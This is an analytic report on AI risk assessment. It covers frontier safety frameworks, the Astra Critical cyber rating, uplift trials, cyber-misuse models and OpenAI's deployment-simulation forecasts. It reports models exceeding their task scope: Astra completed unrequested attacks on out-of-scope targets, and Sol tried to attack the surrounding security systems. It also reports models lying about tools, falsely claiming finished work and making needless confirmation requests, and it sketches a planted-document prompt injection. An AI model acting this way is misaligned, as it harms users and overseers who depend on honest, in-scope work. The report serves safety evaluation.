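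The framework also ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a smaller or retrained version of an OpenAI model that was below the High level, unless there is reason to believe that the new version's capabilities have increased significantly. This saves a lot of testing, but any error in the original assessment carries over to every version made from that model.

### How companies order cheap tests and closer study

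OpenAI's framework comes closest to the tiers of a chemical assessment. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research. It focuses on "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model can therefore pass every test in the framework and still harm many people in smaller ways.

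Every model covered by the rules first goes through what OpenAI calls *scalable evaluations*, automated tests that each have an alarm level the company sets beforehand. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. If no test reached its alarm level, the group may conclude that the model is below the High level and recommend no further action. Otherwise it can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a *deep dive*, which may include expert testers, outside evaluators or laboratory studies.

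A dangerous model that the automated tests miss may never get a deep dive. OpenAI plans periodic deep dives to check that the automated tests still work, and their value as a check depends heavily on how often it does them.

The alarm levels are also only part of the decision, which OpenAI bases on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argue that emerging safety practices for the most capable AI systems often depart from the general risk management standards they take as their model. Under those standards, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it analyses anything. Discretion lets a committee disregard a score that it has good reason to distrust, but the committee could also dismiss a score because it is inconvenient, and outsiders would find it hard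 to tell which had happened.

When OpenAI published its current Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it expected to update it before any of its models reached "Critical", the higher of the framework's two levels. Astra reached that level before the update. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. The old definitions still applied in late October. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) uses the April 2025 version to explain the rating of another new model, Terra. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include a new edition of the document that describes how its models should behave, but no new Preparedness Framework.

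Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to have an even clearer two-step rule. From October 2024, it gave models a preliminary assessment, followed by a comprehensive one if a model was notably more capable than the last model given the full set of tests. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes the original policy behind this rule. The policy tied levels of capability to required safeguards and committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, of February 2026, changed the policy substantially.

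The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It relies on Risk Reports, sets out a procedure for external review, and covers the old safety levels in an appendix. Anthropic has also clarified that it remains free to pause even where the policy does not require it. External review may well catch errors that a fixed threshold would miss, but an outsider who learns that a Claude model has failed a test can now predict less about what Anthropic will do next.

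Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, whose third version appeared in September 2025, includes a conservative first screen. The framework defines "critical capability levels" and pairs them with early warning tests, whose alert thresholds are low enough for a model to cross before it reaches the critical level. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cybersecurity in 2025, although DeepMind judged that it had not reached the critical level. The company responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards, which is roughly what a failed screen should lead to.

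### Precautionary ratings

Sometimes closer study neither clears a model nor shows it to be dangerous before the planned release. The developer must then decide how to treat the model.

In July 2025, OpenAI applied its High rating and the matching safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and operate a computer. The company defined High as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it had no definitive evidence that the system could do so. Anthropic had done much the same two months earlier with Claude Opus 4. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted to make biological weapons.

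A precautionary rating puts the burden of proof on the developer, much as the European guidance on bees puts it on pesticide makers. The rating is a decision about what to do under uncertainty, but people often misread it as a finding. When OpenAI rated the agent High in biology, for example, it had established only that its tests could not show the agent to be below High.

### A worst-case test of open weights

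In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss model. The safeguards on such a model are easy to remove, so a test without them fairly represents the access that some users will have. For a model behind a company's own interface, the same test represents access that most attackers would have to work to get.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained gpt-oss before anyone else could, trying to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and gave it a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking competitions. They then compared the results with those of other models.

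The retrained gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI o3, a model available only through OpenAI, which had already rated it below High in both fields. The retrained model may have slightly increased the biology capabilities available from open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

The argument is mostly sound. If o3 is below High and the retrained model is below o3, the retrained model is below High too. This depends on OpenAI having been right about o3, and on the tests ranking the two models in the same order as real misuse would. The testers also had OpenAI's expertise in training models, which few attackers share. But the bound has to hold for much longer than usual. A company can withdraw a hosted model when somebody finds a better way to elicit dangerous behaviour, but copies of gpt-oss will still be around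 when training methods have improved.

### Astra's path to the Critical level

Astra went through most of these stages in under a month. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human involvement, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

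On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessment, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began more testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards.

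OpenAI announced the result of the closer study on 1 September. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, in which models write attacks for publicly known software flaws. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, meaning that Astra might have seen some answers in training. In a screen, contamination errs on the safe side because it makes a fail more likely, but a fail that may come from memory is weak evidence. The company therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better than Sol on this test and used two previously unknown flaws while doing so.

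Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. In the browser, it found a way to run commands on the computer when someone opened a file. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary account to full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold, and released it two days later with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted. The company had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity only in February.

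The published examples support the conclusion fairly well. They involve real software that its makers had tried hard to protect, and contamination can't explain the discovery of unknown flaws. But a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. OpenAI either had more evidence than it published or interpreted its threshold cautiously, which is easy to defend for flaws this severe.

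The 25 days between the two announcements also mattered because, under OpenAI's rules, a finding of "cannot rule out" left the company more freedom than a Critical designation would have. OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. While it had found only that it could not rule out that level, it was able to continue some of the work under stricter controls, and on 28 August it restarted a large training run for a future version of Astra.

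### Two tests that ranked the models differently

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. These are automatic filters that look for signs of an attack. The institute published its findings on 28 September 2026. As The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs. The figure for Sol was 6.3 per cent. (A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software that they depend on.)

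OpenAI had found the reverse. It gave Sol and Astra the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment and tested whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none.

The two results are compatible. OpenAI counted attempted attacks and the institute counted completed ones, so a model that attempts fewer attacks but succeeds much more often could still complete more. The tasks were also different, and the institute may have tested an earlier version of Astra. Even so, OpenAI's figure alone would have given readers good reason to think that Astra stays within its task when its filters are off, and the institute found with just one different set of tasks that it often does not.

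Both groups removed safeguards and measured what the models did unasked. Neither percentage estimates what happens in ordinary use, where the filters are on and most people never give a model a task of this kind. The percentages are not full worst cases either, because a determined attacker would ask for the behavior.

### Whether such screens exaggerate the risk

One objection to a conservative first screen is that it makes models look more dangerous than they are. Almost nobody uses a chatbot with the safeguards off, expert knowledge and money for thousands of attempts, so a test under those conditions would greatly overestimate average risk.

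The usual defense of a conservative screen is that it identifies what needs closer study. The screen of the treated nets greatly overstated the children's dose, but this did no harm because a refined assessment followed. A model that fails a screen should likewise get better tests, and the developer should replace the first result when it has a better one.

That reply is right about chemicals still under assessment but only partly right about AI, where a fail often brings restrictions immediately. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged its limits would stop some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards might slow or stop tasks not directly related to cybersecurity. Any exaggeration in the screen therefore harms the people who needed those tasks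 done.

These drawbacks are acceptable for a few weeks when the alternative might be a disaster on the scale that OpenAI's framework addresses. They are harder to justify if nobody then does the closer study. If a precautionary rating stays in place for years and nobody checks whether it was right, it becomes a permanent restriction based on a test that was never meant to justify one.

A worst-case rating does not reflect how customers actually use a model. Help Net Security reports that Terra meets the same Critical threshold as Astra, has the same protections, and is available to all of OpenAI's Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users. OpenAI's example of high-volume work for Terra is reading invoices and entering the details into accounting software. Terra's rating would be the same whether every customer used it for bookkeeping or a tenth of them were trying to break into banks.

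## Refining the estimate after a failed screen

A failed screen leaves open how many people would use the model to do harm, and how much more harm there would be than if nobody had it. For misuse, an assessor can estimate the extra harm by multiplying a few quantities:

Extra harm per year = N × U × (P₁ − P₀) × D × (1 − B)

N is the number of people or groups who try to cause the harm in a year, and U is the share of them who use the model. P₀ is their chance of success without the model, and P₁ is their chance with it. D is the damage from one success, and B is the share of that damage that existing defences prevent.

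The formula subtracts P₀ because some attempts would have succeeded anyway. An assessor estimating B can easily count defences twice. For example, if P₀ comes from real frauds, spam filters have already lowered it, so B should cover only what happens afterwards, such as a bank recovering the money.

A model can fail a screen badly and still add little harm, because one small factor makes the whole product small. But the assessor needs evidence that the factor is small, and this evidence is often hard to get.

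### A fraud example

Suppose a model fails a screen because it writes very convincing messages impersonating the recipient's bank. Each year 1,000 fraudsters try this kind of fraud, once each, and 1 per cent of them succeed without the model. Under the screen's assumptions, all 1,000 use the model and their success rate rises to 10 per cent, which gives 1,000 × 0.09, or 90, extra successes a year.

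The assessor then looks for better data. Police records and interviews suggest that only a fifth of the fraudsters would use this model, and a trial with volunteers gives a success rate of 2 per cent. The refined estimate is 200 × 0.01, or 2 extra successes. This is 45 times lower than the first estimate, because the share of users reduces it by a factor of five and the smaller uplift reduces it by a factor of nine.

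If each success costs a victim $20,000 and banks recover half of it, the refined estimate of the loss is $20,000 a year. The screening estimate, which assumed that banks recover nothing, would have been $1.8 million a year.

Both estimates keep the number of fraudsters at 1,000, which may be too low. A model that makes fraud easier could attract people who would otherwise never have tried. Their chance of success without the model was zero, so each adds the full 2 per cent. A hundred such newcomers would add 2 successes a year, doubling the refined estimate. Assessors refining a failed screen naturally look for inputs that were too high, but they should also check for inputs that were too low.

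### Replacing single numbers with ranges

The refined inputs are uncertain too. In the table below, the assessor is 90 per cent sure that each input lies between its low and high values. The last column shows how the estimate changes when one input varies across its range while the others stay at their central values.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Extra successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
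| Fraudsters | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1 to 4 |
| Share who use the model | 10% | 20% | 40% | 1 to 4 |
| Success rate with the model | 1.2% | 2% | 6% | 0.4 to 10 |

The increase in success rate contributes most of the uncertainty in the estimate. It ranges from 0.2 to 5 percentage points, a factor of five either way, while the number of fraudsters and the share of users each vary by only a factor of two. If the three inputs are independent and lognormal, the combined 90 per cent range is about 0.3 to 13 extra successes, and the increase in success rate accounts for 73 per cent of the variance on the logarithmic scale.

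The assessor can use this to decide what to study next. Knowing the exact number of fraudsters would hardly narrow the range, which would still run from 0.35 to 12. Knowing the exact increase in success would narrow it to between 0.75 and 5.3. A better trial would therefore help much more here than a better count of fraudsters.

The median is still 2, but the mean is 3.9, because the high values pull it up. An assessor who reports the median as the expected harm would understate it by almost half. The assumption that use and uplift are independent is also doubtful, since fraudsters will probably use a model more if it helps them more. If the two rose and fell together perfectly, the range would widen to between 0.2 and 22, and the mean would rise to 5.8.

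The damage per fraud can have an even longer tail. If 199 frauds in every 200 cost $10,000 and the other one costs $2 million, the average is still about $20,000, but half of it comes from the $2 million fraud. At 2 extra successes a year, a fraud that large would happen about once a century, so an assessor who looked at ten years of losses would probably miss it.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

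Engineers have long done this kind of calculation, called *probabilistic risk assessment*, for nuclear plants and spacecraft. For a nuclear plant, they work out which sequences of events could damage the reactor core, estimate the probability of each event, and combine the probabilities. Much of the evidence comes from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) explains why this doesn't carry over directly. Nobody can break a neural network into components with known failure rates. The system may also fail in ways its designers never considered, and retraining can change its behaviour. The paper therefore asks assessors for bands of likelihood and severity, each roughly a power of ten wide, instead of precise probabilities.

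The paper's assessors start from a list of the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to tools and data, and the parts of society it could affect. They take one item at a time and ask what harm would become possible if that item reached the highest level plausible for the system while the others stayed the same. They then trace a path from the item to the harm. In one example, an assistant can add outside documents to its knowledge base. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, and the assistant later retrieves it while answering a routine question and forwards private data to an unauthorised party.

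Assessors can follow such a path forwards from the capability or backwards from the harm. Working backwards is a good way to find missing links. Someone who started from "more people lose money to fraud" would soon ask whether there might be more fraudsters, a question that was missing from the hypothetical screen.

The bands reflect how little anyone knows, but they limit what the result can be used for. An input known only to the nearest power of ten can be off by a factor of about three either way. If four such inputs were all off by that much in the same direction, their product would be off by a factor of about 100. Wisakanto and colleagues accept this because they prioritize breadth and would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Their method is therefore better for finding neglected risks than for deciding whether a particular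 risk falls just below a limit.

### Quantitative models of AI-enabled cyber attacks

Cyberattacks are better documented than most kinds of misuse, and researchers have gone further in modeling them. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the general method.

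Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage in dollars. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers split the attack into steps such as getting in, moving between machines and taking data. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so the model multiplies the steps' probabilities, each conditional on success in the step before.

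Because the steps' probabilities multiply, the effect of AI help depends heavily on which step it improves. An attack with ten steps that each work 90 per cent of the time succeeds 35 per cent of the time. Raising all ten to 95 per cent brings that to 60 per cent, less than double. But if one step works only 5 per cent of the time and AI raises it to 50 per cent, the whole attack becomes ten times as likely to succeed. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives movement through large codebases as an example of a bottleneck that such a model might reveal.

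Murray and colleagues took figures for the baseline without AI from government agencies, police, security companies and the specialist press, and an expert reviewed each model. The data are limited because attackers rarely publish their failures and many victims don't disclose attacks.

The effect of AI is harder still to estimate, because nobody has measured it directly. The researchers described a benchmark task, such as exploiting a real software flaw, and asked experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI that could do it. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, each expert had to give 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, discuss them with the others, and revise them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts. A simulation then combined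 these ranges into a distribution of annual losses.

AI at the level of October 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur phishing. The increase came mainly from more attackers in some scenarios, and from a higher chance of success or greater damage in others.

The two exceptions were espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the estimated losses fell. This was partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. But they also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline had, which cut off the high values and lowered the mean. That part of the fall is an artefact, and any refined assessment that replaces a wide range with a narrow one can make the risk appear lower in the same way, even if the assessor has learned nothing new about it.

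Estimates from human and simulated experts can be compared only for ransomware against small businesses. The two groups roughly agreed on probabilities, but the humans expected much larger increases in total losses, sometimes more than ten times as large. If the simulated experts' loss estimates were equally low elsewhere, the other eight models understate the risk. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, which seems right. The models are more useful for showing where experts disagree and which measurement would resolve the most uncertainty.

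The estimates also leave out how defenders would respond, so they are probably too high. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* describes reliance on expert judgement as a starting point, with uplift studies expected to supply more of the inputs later.

### A laboratory trial of uplift

The best direct evidence on uplift in a physical task comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. The researchers assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI models.

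The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used materials chosen to be safe. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The evaluators did not know which group a sample came from.

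The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At the start these were the Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 series, Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 series. GPT-5 was added on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, late in the trial. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial kept the screen's pessimistic assumption about safeguards but replaced its assumption about skill.

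The researchers' preregistered main measure was the share of participants who completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did so (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting success by three quarters and with AI multiplying it by two and a half.

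Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They chose to do this after seeing the data, so the model's estimates deserve less weight than the main result. The model suggests that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86 per cent probability that the effect was positive. The estimate for the three central tasks as a sequence was 1.32.

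Other measures also suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). When the researchers split the later tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached every step except the end of the DNA task, where the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials.

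This trial would supply P₀ and P₁ for the fraud formula, but not the overall chance that a novice could make a weapon. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and did the tasks separately without joining them into one project. A novice making a weapon would also have to get a laboratory and materials and combine the tasks, and a model might help with some of these steps.

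### Two readings of the trial

Benchmarks had suggested that AI would help novices far more than it did in the laboratory. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They did those tasks on a computer, though some tasks lasted up to 13 hours. The lower end of that interval is just above the upper end of the interval for a typical laboratory task.

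On one reading, the benchmarks overstated the risk. Experts usually write the questions, and a novice can't use a model as an expert would. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that recent models working alone scored 55 to 61 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong, while novices using models scored 28 per cent. Much of the information a model can provide evidently fails to reach the person using it, even before any lab work begins. Hong and colleagues found signs of this in the laboratory too. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

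The opposing reading is that the trial was too small and its models too old. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, but the internet group succeeded only 6.6 per cent of the time. Doubling the odds would have raised that rate to about 12 per cent, and a trial of this size would have detected the increase only 36 per cent of the time. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk.

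The two readings predict different things about newer models. If the novices failed because laboratory work takes practised hands, better advice will help only a little, but if they failed because the advice was wrong, better models could help a lot. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found frequent incorrect advice in the participants' conversations with the models. They also report that 2026 models are more accurate than mid-2025 ones. The results for growing cells also support the second explanation, since more than half of the internet group managed it, although experts had expected it to depend heavily on hands-on skill.

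The evidence therefore favours the second reading for newer models. Correct advice doesn't guarantee that a novice can complete an experiment, and only another trial could show how many would now succeed. The existing trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices a fourfold improvement on a typical laboratory task within eight weeks, but it can't rule out a doubling.

An assessor could reasonably use 2.6, the top of the interval, as a cautious multiplier for a novice with one of those models. Using 0.79 or 1.0 because the main result was not significant would wrongly treat a failure to detect an effect as proof that there was none.

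### When to stop refining

Refining the estimate is worth the money only while it could change the decision. Suppose the developer in the fraud example would accept up to 50 extra frauds a year. With the ranges in the table, the chance of exceeding that limit is about one in 400, so more research would waste money unless the assessor doubts the ranges. If the limit were 5, the chance would be about one in five, and a better trial of the success rate would be worth paying for.

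Sometimes the decision is still open but no data could settle it. For example, Murray and colleagues point out that nobody can run a realistic trial of elite state hackers attacking espionage targets. An assessor who replaces the pessimistic assumption about these hackers with a result from students or ordinary security professionals is answering a different question. The assessor should keep the pessimistic value and explain why, much as in a precautionary rating.

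Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers have full access to the model's abilities, because determined people still get round its safeguards. They suggest that later versions could multiply the estimate by the chance of getting access. That chance has to come from tests with persistent attackers, since refusal rates on single requests are a poor guide to it.

Rare disasters are another input that experts can't estimate well by intuition. The possibility of a catastrophe may hardly affect an expert's best guess or range for the average damage. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount. For an attack with no precedent, even that probability would be a guess, and a limit on access is easier to defend than a numerical estimate.

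A measurement should replace a pessimistic assumption only for the people, tasks and models that the researchers tested. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released much stronger models since. A developer assessing one of those models can still learn from the trial how novices work and where they get stuck. But the developer should go back to the pessimistic value for uplift until someone has run a trial with a comparable model.

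## Forecasting how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use

Many harms from AI systems involve no attacker. During an ordinary task, a chatbot may invent a fact, claim to have run a search it never ran, or encourage a delusion. To assess such harms, a developer needs the *misbehaviour rate*, the share of a model's replies or tasks that show a defined undesired behaviour. The rate has to hold for the *deployment distribution*, the mix of requests and situations in actual use.

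Difficult test questions can't show how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts set, used for GPT-5.4, consists of real conversations that went wrong with earlier models. But a company with a popular product has a record of what people asked its previous model. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, which replays that record with the new model before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and test it on four of OpenAI's releases.

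### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method has five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and deletes everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
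4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list and fixes a *grader* for each one. A grader is a set of instructions that another AI model uses to decide whether a reply shows that misbehaviour. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

The result is a population average because the choice in the first step is random. The average is over messages, so a user who sends ten times as many messages as another counts ten times as much.

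The fifth step is unusual in exposure assessment because a developer can count how often its model misbehaved after release. Dellarco and colleagues could check their estimates only against other modelled estimates.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after software had removed identifying information. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Of the 20 categories of misbehaviour they tracked, eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or the reinforcement of delusions. The other nine mostly involved deception or evasion, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking did all the grading.

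### Forecasting the direction of change

The easiest question is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. To answer it, Williams and colleagues compared a simulation of each new model with a simulation of its predecessor. They also compared the models' scores on the Challenging Prompts. Those prompts cover only nine of the categories, all disallowed content, so there were 27 cases across three model changes.

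In 13 of these cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13, and the Challenging Prompts in 7. In the other 14 cases, where the rate changed less, the simulation was right 8 times and the prompts 9 times, which is hardly better than chance.

Of the five cases that make up the difference between 12 and 7, three involve extremism, where no model failed any of the Challenging Prompts, so the scores could not show a change. The other two involve help with violent crime. The advantage is real, since a test that every model passes is useless for forecasting, but a larger set of difficult prompts might have reduced it.

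The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84 per cent of the large changes across all 20 categories. The 92 per cent figure in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* covers only the nine categories that the Challenging Prompts also measure, although the article gives it alongside the 20.

### Forecasting the rate itself

Applying a limit on failures requires a forecast of the failure rate, as well as whether it will rise or fall. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues measured the error by dividing the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller. The median error was 1.5. If the forecast was 10 cases per 100,000 replies, an error of that size would mean an actual rate of about 7 or 15, and half of the errors were larger.

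Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between 60 forecasts and the actual rates. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the rates of GPT-5.2.

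The table shows six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| False claims of finished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
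| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was excellent. The rate tripled, and repeating the old figure would have missed the increase. The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast was well below GPT-5.2's rate, but the actual rate rose to three times GPT-5.2's, or 21 times the forecast. The hypothetical assistant with a billion messages a week would have 352,000 cases a week instead of the 17,000 implied by the forecast.

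Before they saw the outcomes, Williams and colleagues had registered a test of whether the simulation would beat the previous model's rates. They scored each forecast like this:

Score = −[K × ln(r) + (N − K) × ln(1 − r)] ÷ N

Here r is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies checked, and K is the number that the grader flagged. Lower scores are better, and the best possible forecast is the observed rate, K ÷ N. The simulation scored better than the old rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (P = 0.66), so the test gave no evidence that the simulation was more accurate overall.

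This score gives more weight to common misbehaviour. A 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts worsened the simulation's score more than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, and without fabricated facts its average would have been better than the old rates' average. The result also depends heavily on a single input in this category. The registered file listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, and correcting that error raised the P value from 0.20 to 0.66.

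Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where it mattered most, coming closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 steadier ones. Before release, however, a developer has only the forecast to suggest which categories will change. In eight categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's actual rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and in four of those it was closer than the old rate to GPT-5.4's actual rate. In this one release, then, a forecast of a large change was no more reliable than assuming no change.

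The simulation forecast rates more accurately than the Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (P = 0.047). The prompts were a weak baseline, because the researchers converted test scores into rates by fitting a line for each category to results from only three earlier models. For non-violent crime, the resulting forecast was 0.7 cases per 100,000, while the actual rate was 11.4. The researchers also corrected a mistake in these estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the result as confirmation.

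Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and they registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They could not have fitted the second set to the outcomes, but a developer deciding in March whether to release the model would have had only the first. The first set did not significantly beat either the old rates (P = 0.64) or the Challenging Prompts (P = 0.13).

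### Finding new kinds of misbehaviour

Graders count only the misbehaviour somebody thought to list, and the audit in the third step is meant to find the rest. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues report that their audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 would have found it before release. They already knew about the behaviour when they ran the audit, and it was fairly common, so they call the result limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity.

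For GPT-5.4 they predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, and their audit of real conversations after release found none. The threshold follows from the sample size. At that rate, 700,000 conversations would contain about 20 cases on average, and the chance of fewer than ten is about 0.5 per cent. The argument also depends on the audit detecting every misbehaviour that occurs ten or more times, which is a strong assumption because nobody has described the new behaviour in advance.

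### Errors from the simulation and errors from old conversations

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated product differs from the real one, or because people ask the new model different things. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to messages from its own real conversations. The forecast error then splits into two factors:

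Forecast ÷ actual rate = (forecast ÷ self-replay rate) × (self-replay rate ÷ actual rate)

The first factor is the effect of using GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's. The second is the effect of the simulated environment, since the model and the conversations are the same on both sides of the comparison. The two effects can cancel, making the forecast exactly right by luck, as when the old conversations double the rate and the environment halves it.

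The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real product, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging because a company can repair its own software more easily than it can predict its users. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came out only about three months apart, so the finding may not hold for a release that gives people something new to try.

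The actual rates also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates and found that the median variation within one model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next. The change between models was larger only among the most variable categories. OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions during these periods, so users' habits cannot explain all of the variation.

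Any misbehaviour rate is an average over particular weeks, and a developer should state which ones. The actual rates for GPT-5.4 cover only two weeks of March. The GPT-5.2 conversations in the study ended on 31 January, and Williams and colleagues now think forecasts should probably use the most recent traffic available.

### Whether a model can tell that it is in a simulation

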